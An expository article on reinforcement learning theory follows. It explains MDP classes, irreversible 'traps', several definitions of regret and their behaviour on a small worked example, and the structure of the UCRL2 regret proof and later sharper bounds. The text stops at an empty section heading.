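# Regret bounds and asymptotic optimality in reinforcement learning, and why they do not protect against unrecoverable errors

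## Agents, environments and traps

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Much of the field's theory consists of guarantees, which are theorems showing that an algorithm will do well in every environment of a certain class. Most of these theorems depend on the agent trying everything often enough to learn which actions bring reward. This raises the question of whether any such guarantee is possible when some trials cannot be repeated. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use the word "catastrophe" for an error that nothing done later can repair. Their example is a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. Moldovan and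 Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, observe that most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them reasonably well.

### The agent and its environment

In the standard model, the agent chooses an action at each discrete time step, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy assigns to each history a probability distribution over the next action, and an environment assigns to each history and action a probability distribution over the next observation and reward. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), uses these definitions and assumes only that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations.

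Most of the literature assumes the narrower setting of a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent observes the state, and the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, which has a single state and resembles a row of slot machines with fixed but unknown odds. An agent that fully knows the MDP can act optimally with a stationary policy, which depends only on the current state. A learner has to base its choices on what it has seen so far, so its policy depends on the history.

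A general environment need not satisfy the Markov assumption. Its response may depend on the whole history, it may have infinitely many states, and some mistakes may be impossible to undo. Formally, one can treat any environment as an MDP by making each history a state. But histories only grow, so the agent would never visit the same state twice and could not learn by returning to a state and trying a different action.

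Returning matters because the agent has to explore. It starts out not knowing the environment and learns what an action does mainly by taking it. An agent that always takes the action that looks best so far may never discover a better one, but experimenting means giving up reward it already knows how to get. In a bandit this conflict is mild, because pulling a bad arm loses only one step's reward and the agent has the same choice again at the next step. An agent that acts at random with probability 1/*t* at step *t*, and otherwise picks the arm with the best record, comes close to optimal behaviour in the long run. With more than one state, an experiment also moves the agent somewhere else, and it may not get the same choice again.

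### Adding up reward over time

Over an endless run the sum of rewards can be infinite, so theorists need another way to compare policies. One way is discounting, which multiplies the reward at each step *t* by a weight *w*(*t*), with the weights chosen to have a finite sum. The value of a policy is then its expected weighted reward from the present on, usually divided by the total remaining weight so that it lies between 0 and 1. If *W*(*t*) is the sum of all weights from step *t* onwards and ε is a small number, the effective horizon at step *t* is the smallest *k* for which *W*(*t* + *k*)/*W*(*t*) ≤ ε, which means that the next *k* steps carry all but a fraction ε of the remaining weight.

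The most common scheme is geometric discounting, *w*(*t*) = γᵗ for a constant γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, the next 459 steps carry 99% of the weight, however long the agent has been running. Under the weights 1/*t*², the horizon lengthens over time, and at step *t* it covers roughly the next 99*t* steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that ignoring everything beyond the effective horizon changes the value of a policy by at most ε. Discounting can therefore make late damage barely affect a policy's value. For an agent with γ = 0.99, everything more than 1,000 steps in the future, including the agent's own destruction, carries less than a ten-thousandth of the total weight.

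The alternative is the gain, the long-run average reward per step. Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, define it as the lower limit of the expected total reward over *H* steps divided by *H*, as *H* grows. They use a lower limit because the average may not converge. The gain in general depends on the state in which the agent starts, but not on any finite stretch of good or bad luck.

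*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how far the gain can depart from a short-run average. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where somebody destroys the robot on 1% of trips. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route yields about 89 points per trip on average, and the safe route yields 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route completes an average of 99 deliveries before it is destroyed, earning about 8,900 points in total. On the safe route, it would pass that total on its 112th trip. The direct route's gain is zero, compared with 4 points per step for the safe route.

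### Classes of MDP

Whether an agent can safely experiment depends on which states it can reach from which others. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (Liotet, 2023) gives the textbook definitions, in which a state is recurrent under a fixed policy if an agent that leaves it is certain to return, and transient otherwise. A recurrent class is a set of recurrent states that all lead to one another and that the agent never leaves once it enters. The standard classes of MDP differ in the conditions they place on these sets.

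| Class | Requirement | Traps possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | Under every policy, all states form a single recurrent class | No |
| Communicating | For any two states, some policy leads from the one to the other | No |
| Weakly communicating | A communicating set of states, plus states that every policy eventually leaves for good | No |
| Multichain | None | Yes |

Each class contains the ones above it. Many papers also use the unichain class, in which every policy has one recurrent class and perhaps some transient states. The unichain class contains the ergodic MDPs and lies within the weakly communicating class.

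Being ergodic is a much stronger condition than being communicating. As *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) explains, an MDP is ergodic if every policy eventually leads from any state to any other, and communicating if some policy does. Joining two separate ergodic MDPs with a pair of actions, one leading across and one leading back, produces a communicating MDP, since the agent can always get from one half to the other. The result is not ergodic, because a policy that never uses the connecting actions stays in one half for ever.

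In a weakly communicating MDP the optimal gain is the same from every state, because the agent can always reach the best part of the environment and the steps it takes to get there do not affect the long-run average. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2009) covers only this class because in a general MDP the agent may end up in a state from which it cannot reach the high-reward states, and no learning algorithm can remedy that. Outside the class the optimal gain can differ from state to state. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) points out that a single run may also miss relevant parts of the state space, which leaves gaps in the data. According to Lee and Ryu, most earlier average-reward analyses of policy gradient methods (which improve a policy by small adjustments to its parameters) covered only ergodic or unichain MDPs.

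Authors define these terms differently, so a theorem about "ergodic" environments may assume that every policy visits every state, or only that some policy would let the agent go back. *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses "ergodic" as in the table, while Lee and Ryu also require that no policy drive the process round a fixed cycle. Moldovan and Abbeel use it for a much weaker condition, usually called "communicating", in which some policy leads from any state to any other. Baumann and colleagues apply the word to a stream of rewards whose average along one endless run equals the average over many parallel runs. Leike's thesis keeps the strong sense of "ergodic" but says "weakly communicating" where others say "communicating". "Multichain" also has a narrower use. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*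 (2021) it means that at least one policy has two or more recurrent classes, so the two joined MDPs described above would be both communicating and multichain.

### What a trap is

Informally, a trap is a state from which even the best policy earns less in the long run than was possible before entering it. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) makes this exact for MDPs with finitely many states and actions. Let *V*(*s*, γ) be the highest discounted value that any policy can achieve from state *s*, multiplied by 1 − γ to keep it between 0 and 1. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*, γ) be the same quantity when the agent must first take action *a*. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the agent plans further ahead, and the two quantities converge to limits *V*⁰(*s*) and *Q*⁰(*s*, *a*). Action *a* enters a trap if *Q*⁰(*s*, *a*) < *V*⁰(*s*).

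The limit removes every temporary loss. It also connects the definition to the classes of MDP, because *V*⁰(*s*) equals the optimal gain from *s*. If the optimal gain is the same from every state, where an action leads makes no difference in the limit, so no action can enter a trap. The first three rows of the table therefore have "No" in the last column.

Kosoy's paper also gives the smallest example, which is the running example from here on. It has two states and two actions. In state 1, action *a* gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent there, while action *b* moves it to state 2, where every action gives a reward of 0 and the agent stays forever. In state 1 the limiting value of *a* is 1 and that of *b* is 0, so *b* enters a trap. In state 2 both actions have the value 0, the best available there, so strictly by the definition the agent makes no further mistakes after the single harmful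 step. An agent that knows the rules easily avoids that step, but one that has yet to learn them cannot tell this environment from the one in which *a* and *b* are swapped.

Suppose the example is changed so that state 2 also gives a reward of 1 at every step. Action *b* is still irreversible, but it is not a trap, because both actions now have the limiting value 1 and the agent loses nothing by choosing *b*.

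Next, let state 2 be the better place. Bartlett and Tewari describe an MDP in which state 1 pays slightly less than 1, state 2 pays 1, and one of the two actions in state 1 leads across with a small probability at each attempt. Nothing leads back. The diameter, the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to connect, is therefore infinite, which would defeat any proof that relies on a finite one. Yet there is no trap here either. The limiting value is 1 from both states, and this holds even for the action of staying in state 1, since the agent can always cross later. An agent that puts off crossing for ever will earn less than it could have, although none of its actions entered a trap. Avoiding traps is not enough for doing well. (Strictly, this MDP is not even weakly communicating, since a policy can hold the agent in state 1 for good. It belongs to the multichain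 class and has no traps.)

In a third variant, *b* is a serious but recoverable error. The agent earns nothing for 1,000 steps and then returns to state 1. The value after the error is γ¹⁰⁰⁰. With γ = 0.999 that is about 0.37, so the agent has lost well over half of the value it could have had. With γ = 0.99999 it is about 0.99, and it approaches 1 as γ does. The error is therefore not a trap under the definition, however large the loss would be for an agent with a short horizon. Kosoy bounds the loss from such errors by 1 − γ times a quantity closely related to the bias span, which regret proofs use to measure how much total reward can depend on the starting state.

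The crash is the original example, with state 2 as the wreck. The delivery robot example adds chance. If the robot takes the direct route through the crowd once and the safe route ever after, its limiting value is 0.99 × 4 = 3.96 points per step, compared with 4 if it never takes the direct route. So the robot enters a trap in Kosoy's sense every time it takes the direct route, including the 99 in 100 trips from which it returns unharmed.

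An irreversible move is not necessarily bad, so a safety criterion based only on whether the agent is able to return may give different results from one based on reward. Moldovan and Abbeel use a return-based criterion, counting a policy as safe if an agent recalled at a random moment could still return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability. Their example is a skier who avoids a slope into a valley with no lift. This criterion can be applied without knowing the rewards, which helps an agent that has not learned them yet, but it also rules out one-way moves to better states.

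Kosoy's criterion also has a weakness. Moldovan and Abbeel remark that in most environments some unlucky sequence of events can always break the system. If every action carries at least a small risk of destruction at every step, destruction is eventually certain under any policy. The limiting value is then 0 everywhere, so no action counts as entering a trap, not even steering off a cliff. Distinguishing careful from reckless behaviour in such an environment requires comparing values at a fixed, finite horizon.

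## Regret: reward lost against the best policy

Regret compares two totals over a fixed number of steps: the reward the best policy would have earned, and the reward the learning agent earns. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, define the regret of a policy π over *T* steps as

*R*(*T*) = max over all policies π′ of E[*r*₁ + … + *r*_T | π′] − E[*r*₁ + … + *r*_T | π],

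where *r*_t is the reward at step *t* and E stands for the expected value. Both policies start at the first step of the same environment, and every reward has the same weight. The best policy is the one somebody would choose who already knew the environment, so regret measures what the agent loses by having to learn. It is never negative.

### What "sublinear" means

Take a two-armed bandit in which the left arm always gives a reward of 1 and the right arm always gives 0. The best policy gets a total reward of *T* over *T* steps, so an agent's regret is the number of times it pulls the right arm. An agent that keeps choosing at random on one step in ten pulls the right arm on one step in twenty, so its regret is *T*/20, which grows linearly. Leike and colleagues describe an agent that pulls the right arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. After a million steps it has pulled the right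 arm 20 times, and its regret grows logarithmically with *T*.

Regret is sublinear, written *R*(*T*) = *o*(*T*), if *R*(*T*)/*T* goes to zero as *T* grows. The agent that never stops exploring at random loses 0.05 per step however long it runs. The other agent's average loss per step goes to zero, but its total loss grows without limit and it never stops making wrong pulls.

Low regret in a single environment is trivial to achieve. If the left arm gives 1 more reward per pull than the right, an agent that always pulls left has no regret, but its regret after *T* pulls is *T* if the arms are swapped. A guarantee therefore has to cover a whole class of environments, and theorists call a class learnable if one algorithm has sublinear regret in every environment in it.

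How fast regret must grow depends on how hard the arms are to tell apart. Suppose there are two arms with random rewards, and one is better by *g* on average. The agent needs roughly 1/*g*² pulls of each arm to find out which is better. Each pull of the worse arm loses *g* on average, so the agent loses about 1/*g* while learning. An agent that never finds out loses at most *gT* over *T* steps. The worst case is where these two losses are equal, at *g* = 1/√*T*, which gives a regret of about √*T*. Over a million steps, that is a gap of 0.001 and a regret of about 1,000. With *K* arms, no algorithm can guarantee worst-case regret below the order of √(*KT*). If the gap between the arms stays fixed as *T* grows, logarithmic regret is possible.

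### Comparisons from the first step

Most definitions of regret agree in a bandit, where the agent never leaves its one state, but they give very different results in the running example. Suppose the agent takes action *a* ten times, earning 1 each time, and then takes *b* at step 11. Action *b* gives no reward and moves the agent to the trap, where nothing it does can change its regret. After 1,000 steps the agent has earned 10 and the best policy would have earned 1,000, so its regret is 990. After a million steps, its regret is 999,990.

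Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, use the optimal gain ρ\* as the benchmark instead of the best *T*-step policy:

*R*(*T*) = *T*ρ\* − (*r*₁ + … + *r*_T).

In the running example, the optimal gain from state 1 is 1, so the regret is again 990. Jaksch and colleagues define this measure for MDPs with a finite diameter *D*, where the optimal gain is the same from every state. In such an MDP, the best expected total over *T* steps differs from *T*ρ\* by at most order *D*. This difference does not grow with *T*, so the choice of benchmark hardly matters in a long run.

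The choice of benchmark can matter a great deal in a short run. *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (Liu and Su, 2020) describes an MDP with a poor half and a rich half, joined by a corridor of *N* states in which every step costs 1. Suppose the agent starts in the poor half, where it can earn at most 1 per step, and could earn at most 3 per step in the rich half. If the corridor has 2,000 states and the run lasts 1,000 steps, the agent should stay where it is and earn 1,000. The optimal gain is 3 per step, however, so regret measured against it is 2,000 even for a perfect agent.

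For a fixed γ, the total discounted reward is finite however long the agent runs, so discounting needs a different notion of growth. Kosoy defines regret as the best expected discounted reward from the start minus the agent's own, both multiplied by 1 − γ. The agent does well if this regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1. This corresponds to sublinear regret, with the horizon 1/(1 − γ) replacing *T*. In the running example the regret is γ¹⁰. With γ = 0.9 it is about 0.35, because the horizon is so short that the ten good steps get most of the weight. With γ = 0.999 it is about 0.99, and it approaches 1, the largest possible value, as γ does.

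### Episodes

Many theorems divide time into *K* episodes of *H* steps each, and the environment returns the agent to a starting state after every episode. *A Fully Problem-Dependent Regret Lower Bound for Finite-Horizon MDPs* (2021) writes the regret as

*R*(*K*) = Σₖ [*V*\* − *V*(πₖ)],

where *V*\* is the best expected total reward in one episode and *V*(πₖ) is the expected total for the policy that the agent uses in episode *k*. The paper points out that each episode adds either zero or at least some minimum Γ, the smallest loss that a suboptimal policy can incur. A limit on regret therefore also limits the number of episodes with a suboptimal policy, to the regret divided by Γ.

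Suppose the 1,000 steps of the running example are split into ten episodes of 100 steps. The agent takes *b* at step 11 of the first episode and earns 10 instead of 100. The reset returns it to state 1, and if it takes *a* from then on, its regret stays at 90. The agent loses at most one episode's reward each time it enters the trap, so it can risk entering to learn what the trap is. Resets make learning much easier in general. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the 2017 algorithm UCB-VI with the first regret in this setting that matches the best possible worst-case guarantee up to logarithmic factors, once the number of episodes is large enough. Then an agent using UCB-VI needs hardly more data than one with a simulator it can query about any state and action.

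A second episodic definition has no reset. As Kosoy describes it, each episode adds the difference in reward between the agent's policy and the policy that behaves as the agent did in all earlier episodes and optimally in the current one. In the running example, the first episode again adds 90. The other nine begin in state 2, where even the optimal policy earns nothing, so they add zero. The regret is 90 with or without the reset, but over the 1,000 steps the agent collects 910 units of reward with resets and 10 without them.

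### Regret at the states the agent reached

The same idea can apply at every single step. He, Zhou and Gu (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*, define regret as

*R*(*T*) = Σₜ [*V*\*(*s*ₜ) − *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ)],

where *s*ₜ is the state the agent has reached at step *t*, *V*\* is the highest discounted value achievable from there, and *V*ₜ is the value of continuing with the agent's own policy.

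With γ = 0.99, the best policy in state 1 of the running example is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The agent's policy takes *a* ten times and then *b*, so it is worth 9.6 at step 1 and nothing at step 11. Each of the first eleven steps adds between 90 and 100 to the sum. From step 12 on, both values are zero, so the sum stops growing. The total is about 1,047, which counts the same lost rewards repeatedly because they lie in the discounted future of all eleven steps. Multiplying by 1 − γ converts the total to the scale of single rewards and gives 10.5.

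*Q-learning with Logarithmic Regret* (2020) uses the same sum and rewrites each term as the expected discounted total of the losses from the agent's individual actions. An action's loss is how far it falls short of the best action in the same state. In state 2, every action's loss is zero.

Liu and Su compare the best value at each visited state directly with the rewards the agent collects. Their "γ-regret" is

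*R*(*T*) = Σₜ (1 − γ)*V*\*(*s*ₜ) − Σₜ *r*ₜ.

In the running example, (1 − γ)*V*\* is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. The agent spends eleven steps in state 1 and earns 10, so its γ-regret is 1, whatever the value of γ and however long the run. As γ approaches 1, γ-regret becomes a form of average-reward regret that compares the reward at each step with the optimal gain from the current state. The analyses that Liu and Su reviewed all assumed at least a weakly communicating MDP, where the optimal gain is the same from every state, so the starting state's gain and the current state's gain give the same regret. In the running example, which has a trap, the regret is 990 with the starting state's gain and 1 with the current state's.

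These measures do not count later losses in a trap, so they allow guarantees in environments that have traps. Liu and Su present an algorithm whose γ-regret is of order √(*SAT*)/(1 − γ)^(3/2), up to logarithmic factors, in any MDP with *S* states and *A* actions. The bound holds regardless of which states the agent can reach from which others.

Jaksch and colleagues objected to an earlier measure of this type. They point out that if γ = 0, an agent that always takes the highest immediate reward has no regret, even if it never moves to a state where it could earn more. They also argue that counting late shortfalls as much as early ones in the sum conflicts with the purpose of discounting. Plaut and colleagues raise a similar objection about irreversible errors. Under such a measure, an agent in a state of permanently low reward counts as successful because no action could improve its position.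 In their own definition, the agent and the policy it has to match start in the same state, but each then follows its own sequence of states.

### Counting the bad steps

Another approach counts bad steps instead of adding up losses. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) uses Sham Kakade's "sample complexity of exploration", the number of steps at which the value of the agent's policy from its current state is more than ε below the best possible. An algorithm is PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct in MDPs") if, with probability at least 1 − δ, this number stays below some polynomial in *S*, *A*, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). This bound does not depend on the length of the run.

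With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the running example has 11 bad steps. The agent's policy is far worse than the best one up to and including the step where it takes *b*, and exactly as good afterwards.

Strehl and colleagues note that the definition does not restrict when the agent acts badly or how badly it acts. The number of bad steps can also be very large. For R-MAX, an algorithm that treats insufficiently tried actions as if they were highly rewarding, their limit on that number is of order *S*²*A*/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶). With two states, two actions and the values of γ and ε just used, this is eight trillion steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. They caution that such worst-case figures can be much too pessimistic for MDPs that occur in practice. They also argue that bounds of this kind are easier to obtain than regret bounds and do not depend on quantities such as the diameter, which may be hard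 to determine in advance.

He and colleagues concede that neither their own regret measure nor the count of bad steps can ensure that the agent has learned a good policy, because an agent may enter bad states in its first few steps and be unable to leave them without restarts. They consider this the fundamental limitation of online learning in discounted MDPs.

The table compares each measure for runs of 1,000 and one million steps. Discounted regret is defined over a run with no final step, so its two columns use horizons 1/(1 − γ) of 1,000 and 1,000,000. Its values are the regret divided by 1 − γ.

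| Measure | Benchmark | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret over *T* steps | Best policy from the first step | 990 | 999,990 |
| Regret against the optimal gain | Gain of the starting state | 990 | 999,990 |
| Discounted regret from the start | Best policy from the first step | 990 | 999,990 |
| Episodic regret with resets | Best policy from the starting state in each episode | 90 | 90 |
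| Episodic regret without resets | Best policy from wherever each episode begins | 90 | 90 |
| Regret at visited states, times 1 − γ | Best policy from each state the agent reaches | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| γ-regret, or regret against the current state's gain | Best value or gain from each state the agent reaches | 1 | 1 |
| PAC-MDP count | Best policy from each state the agent reaches, to within ε | 11 steps | 11 steps |

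The trap adds to regret for as long as the agent is in it only in the top three rows. In the fourth row, the loss stops because the agent escapes. In the remaining rows, the agent is still in the trap, but the loss is no longer counted because the benchmark policy is also evaluated from inside the trap.

### What a sublinear bound allows

Even in an environment without traps, an agent with sublinear regret can do a good deal of damage. If regret grows like √*T*, then in a million steps the agent can have about 1,000 accidents that each lose one unit of reward, and in a hundred million steps it can have about 10,000. Accidents become rarer over time, but the bound allows them to continue indefinitely.

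An algorithm that learns more slowly can lose more reward. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) proves the first regret bound for classical Q-learning in discounted MDPs without the usual bonus for untried actions. The bound is close to *T*^(9/10), where *T* is the number of steps. This is sublinear, but over a million steps it still allows a loss of about 250,000 units of reward, or a quarter of a unit per step, ignoring constants.

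The constants can be large. Jaksch and colleagues prove that their algorithm's regret is at most 34·*DS*√(*AT* log(*T*/δ)) with probability 1 − δ. For 10 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 20 and δ = 0.01, the bound exceeds *T*, the most an agent could lose, until about 13 billion steps. The algorithm may do far better than its bound, but they also show that for every algorithm there is an MDP of this size in which it loses at least 670 units of reward in expectation over a million steps.

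A regret bound also limits only the total, so a regret of 1,000 could consist of 1,000 small accidents or one large one. Because regret is an expected value, it could equally be a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing all the reward of a million-step run. Bounds that hold with probability 1 − δ do not limit the loss in the remaining cases. For catastrophes, Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret, not just the average per step, to go to zero as *T* grows.

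Giving accidents a larger penalty does not make the regret bound rule them out. The bounds of Jaksch and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, and for a wider range they grow in proportion to its width. If the penalty for an accident rises from one unit to 1,000, the bound becomes about 1,000 times larger, so it still allows roughly the same number of accidents. The agent may take more care when the penalty is higher, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

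Regret excludes any harm that does not affect the reward. The delivery robot's reward depends only on deliveries and time. If it knocks somebody over without slowing down, its regret is the same as if it had passed them safely. The best policy maximises the same reward, so it may also knock people over.

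## How sublinear regret is proved when every state can be reached again

Jaksch and colleagues proved their regret bound of order *DS*√(*AT*) for an algorithm called UCRL2, and many later proofs for learning without resets follow the same plan. UCRL2 applies the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent considers all the MDPs that fit its experience so far, picks the one in which it could earn the most, and acts as if that were the real one. If the guess is right, the agent earns close to the optimal gain. Otherwise, it soon observes something that contradicts the guess and can narrow down the candidates. This works only if the agent can recover from a wrong guess, which is why the proof assumes a finite diameter.

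### The UCRL2 algorithm

The agent knows which states and actions exist and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. For every state *s* and action *a*, it counts how often it has taken *a* in *s* (call this number *N*). It also records the average reward and how often each next state followed. At step *t*, an MDP counts as plausible if it meets two conditions for every state and action:

- Its mean reward is within √(7 log(2*SAt*/δ) / 2*N*) of the observed average.
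- Its transition probabilities are within √(14*S* log(2*At*/δ) / *N*) of the observed frequencies, where the distance is the sum of the differences over all next states.

For an action the agent has never tried, the formulas use *N* = 1. Both limits are then larger than any possible difference, so every reward and every transition is plausible. As the agent tries the action more often, the limits shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√*N*. The probability that the true MDP is outside the plausible set at step *t* is below δ/(15*t*⁶), and over an endless run these probabilities add up to less than δ.

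The agent then needs the best policy for the best plausible MDP. UCRL2 finds it by extended value iteration, which computes the highest total reward achievable in one step, then in two steps, and so on. At every stage it gives each action the highest plausible reward and moves as much probability as the second condition allows from the least valuable next states to the most valuable one. The procedure stops when a further step adds nearly the same amount, the optimistic gain ρ̃, in every state.

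The agent follows the resulting policy until it has taken some action in some state as many times under this policy as it had before adopting it. Then it updates the plausible set and plans again. Jaksch and colleagues call the period between two updates an episode, although nothing resets the agent. Because the count for some state and action doubles each time, the agent plans at most about *SA* log₂(8*T*/*SA*) times in *T* steps. With 20 states and four actions, that is about 2,300 times in 4.7 billion steps.

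### The proof

The main part of the proof assumes that the true MDP is in the plausible set. The cases where it is not, and the random variation of rewards around their means, add only terms of order √*T* to the regret, up to logarithmic factors.

The proof first uses optimism to bound the optimal gain ρ\*. Since the true MDP is one of the candidates, the best candidate's gain ρ̃ is at least ρ\*, apart from a planning error that shrinks like 1/√*t*. The agent's regret is therefore at most the amount by which its rewards fall short of ρ̃, plus a small correction. This bound is useful because the algorithm has computed ρ̃, while ρ\* is unknown.

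The next step traces the shortfall to errors in the agent's model. Let *h*(*s*) be the bias of state *s* in the optimistic MDP, which is the total future reward from *s* relative to the gain. Let *r̃* and *p̃* be the rewards and transition probabilities of the agent's policy in the optimistic MDP, and *r* and *p* the true ones. The bias satisfies, up to the planning error,

ρ̃ + *h*(*s*) = *r̃*(*s*) + Σ *p̃*(*s*′|*s*) *h*(*s*′),

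where the sum runs over all next states *s*′. In other words, when the reward in a state is below the gain, the agent moves on average to states with a higher bias. Rearranging gives the expected loss in state *s*:

ρ̃ − *r*(*s*) = [*r̃*(*s*) − *r*(*s*)] + Σ [*p̃*(*s*′|*s*) − *p*(*s*′|*s*)] *h*(*s*′) + [Σ *p*(*s*′|*s*) *h*(*s*′) − *h*(*s*)].

The bracket with the two rewards is the error in the estimated reward. The final bracket is the expected change in bias from one step to the next. Over an episode, these changes add up to the difference in bias between the last state and the first, plus random noise that grows like √*T*.

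The middle sum contributes the most to the bound. It is at most the distance between *p̃* and *p*, multiplied by half the bias span. The reward the agent loses here depends on how wrong it is about where its action leads and how much the destination matters.

The proof bounds the span using the assumption that the MDP is communicating. From any state, the agent can reach any other in at most *D* steps on average and then continue as if it had started there. It gives up at most one unit of reward per step on the way, so the biases of two states can differ by at most *D*. The same bound holds in the optimistic MDP, because the planner can always choose the true transition probabilities and follow the same route.

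This step fails in the running example. With *i* steps left, state 1 has value *i* and state 2 has value 0, and no route leads from state 2 to state 1. The difference grows with the length of the run, so the span has no fixed bound. Without such a bound, a small error in a transition probability can reduce the total reward by an arbitrarily large amount.

The last step is to add up the errors. On the *n*-th visit to a state and action, the error in the transition probabilities is of order √(*S*/*n*), ignoring logarithms. The sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√*n* is at most 2√*n*. UCRL2 updates its estimates only when a count doubles, which raises the factor from 2 to 1 + √2. The total of these 1/√*n* terms over all *SA* pairs is largest when the agent divides its *T* steps evenly among the pairs, which makes it of order √(*SAT*). Multiplying by the span *D* and the √*S* from the error gives *D*√*S* ×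 √(*SAT*) = *DS*√(*AT*). With constants and logarithms included, the full bound is 34*DS*√(*AT* log(*T*/δ)).

### The size of the bound and the lower bound

For a small environment with *D* = 10, *S* = 20, *A* = 4 and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below *T*, the most the agent could lose, only after about 4.7 billion steps. Guaranteeing an average loss of at most 0.1 per step takes about 560 billion steps. Without the constant and the logarithm, the bound would fall below *T* after 160,000 steps.

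Jaksch and colleagues prove a regret lower bound of order √(*DSAT*) for every algorithm. They build the hard case from copies of a two-state MDP in which the agent receives reward 0 in one state and 1 in the other. In the reward-1 state, every action leads to the reward-0 state with probability *q* = 4/*D*. In the reward-0 state, every action leads to the reward-1 state with probability *q*, except one action in one copy, which has a slightly higher probability, *q* + ε. The agent has to find this action among about *SA*/4 candidates.

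Distinguishing *q* + ε from *q* takes about *q*/ε² attempts per candidate, so the whole search takes about *SAq*/ε² steps. During the search, the agent loses about ε/(4*q*) per step. The total loss is greatest when ε is just small enough that the search takes the entire run, which makes ε about √(*SAq*/*T*). The loss over *T* steps is then of order √(*SAT*/*q*), or equivalently √(*DSAT*). The diameter matters because each arrival in the paying state yields roughly *D*/4 units of reward, so even a tiny improvement in the chance of getting there is worth finding.

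### Sharper bounds

The upper bound of Jaksch and colleagues exceeds their lower bound by a factor of √(*DS*). *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2019) reduces this gap with a variant called UCRL2B. Its confidence limits use the observed variance as well as the number of visits, so they are narrower for actions whose results vary little. Its regret bound is of order √(*D*Γ*SAT*) plus a term of order *D*²*S*²*A*, where Γ is the largest number of next states that any single action can lead to.

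The improvement from *D* to √*D* comes from a tighter bound on how much the bias of the next state can vary over a run. The proof for UCRL2 allows it to vary by the full span *D* at every step, which gives a variance of order *D*² per step. This cannot happen throughout a run, because no reward exceeds 1 and so the agent's bias can rise by at most 1 per step on average. After a fall of *D*, it needs about *D* steps to rise again before it can fall that far a second time. The total variance over the run is therefore of order *DT* rather than *D*²*T*.

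Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, compare these results with more recent ones. Several later bounds replace the diameter with the bias span of the optimal policy, which is never larger and can be finite when the diameter is not. The best possible order for such bounds is √(span × *SAT*). The 2024 algorithm PMEVI-DT attains it with feasible computation and without knowing the span in advance, but only in extremely long runs. FOCUS, the algorithm Zamir and colleagues propose, attains it in much shorter runs. It adds a bonus to each action's estimated value, with larger bonuses for actions the agent has tried less often, and limits how much the estimated values of different states can differ.

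The table applies these bounds to the environment with *S* = 20 and *A* = 4, assuming that *D* and the span are both 10 and Γ is 20. It omits constants and logarithms. The last column shows how long a run must be for the stated order to apply.

| Result | Order of regret | In the example | Run length required |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 (2010) | *DS*√(*AT*) | 400√*T* | Any |
| UCRL2B (2019) | √(*D*Γ*SAT*) | 126√*T* | 1.6 million steps |
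| PMEVI-DT (2024) | √(span × *SAT*) | 28√*T* | 10⁷⁴ steps |
| FOCUS (2026), span unknown | √(span × *SAT*) | 28√*T* | 3.2 million steps |
| Lower bound (2010) | √(*DSAT*) | 28√*T* | |

Even when an agent can always recover, it does better if it knows the span, which measures how much reward a bad position can lose it. With this knowledge, FOCUS needs only about 320,000 steps in this example. If the environment is also deterministic, its regret stays on the order of span × *SA*, or 800 units, and hardly grows with *T*. If the agent doesn't know the span, some extra loss is unavoidable. Zamir and colleagues construct two communicating MDPs with very different spans and prove that no single algorithm can keep its lower-order losses substantially below span² × *SA* in both.

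Their proof also uses the assumption of communication to connect two measures of regret. It first bounds γ-regret, whose benchmark depends on the agent's current state. In a weakly communicating MDP, ordinary regret exceeds γ-regret by at most (1 − γ) × span × *T*, where the span is the largest difference in discounted value between two states. The span stays bounded as γ approaches 1, so with γ = 1 − 1/*T* the extra term is no larger than a constant. In the running example, state 1 has a discounted value of 1/(1 − γ) and state 2 has a value of 0. The extra term is therefore *T* for every γ, so a sublinear bound on γ-regret no longer gives a sublinear bound on ordinary regret.

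### Posterior sampling

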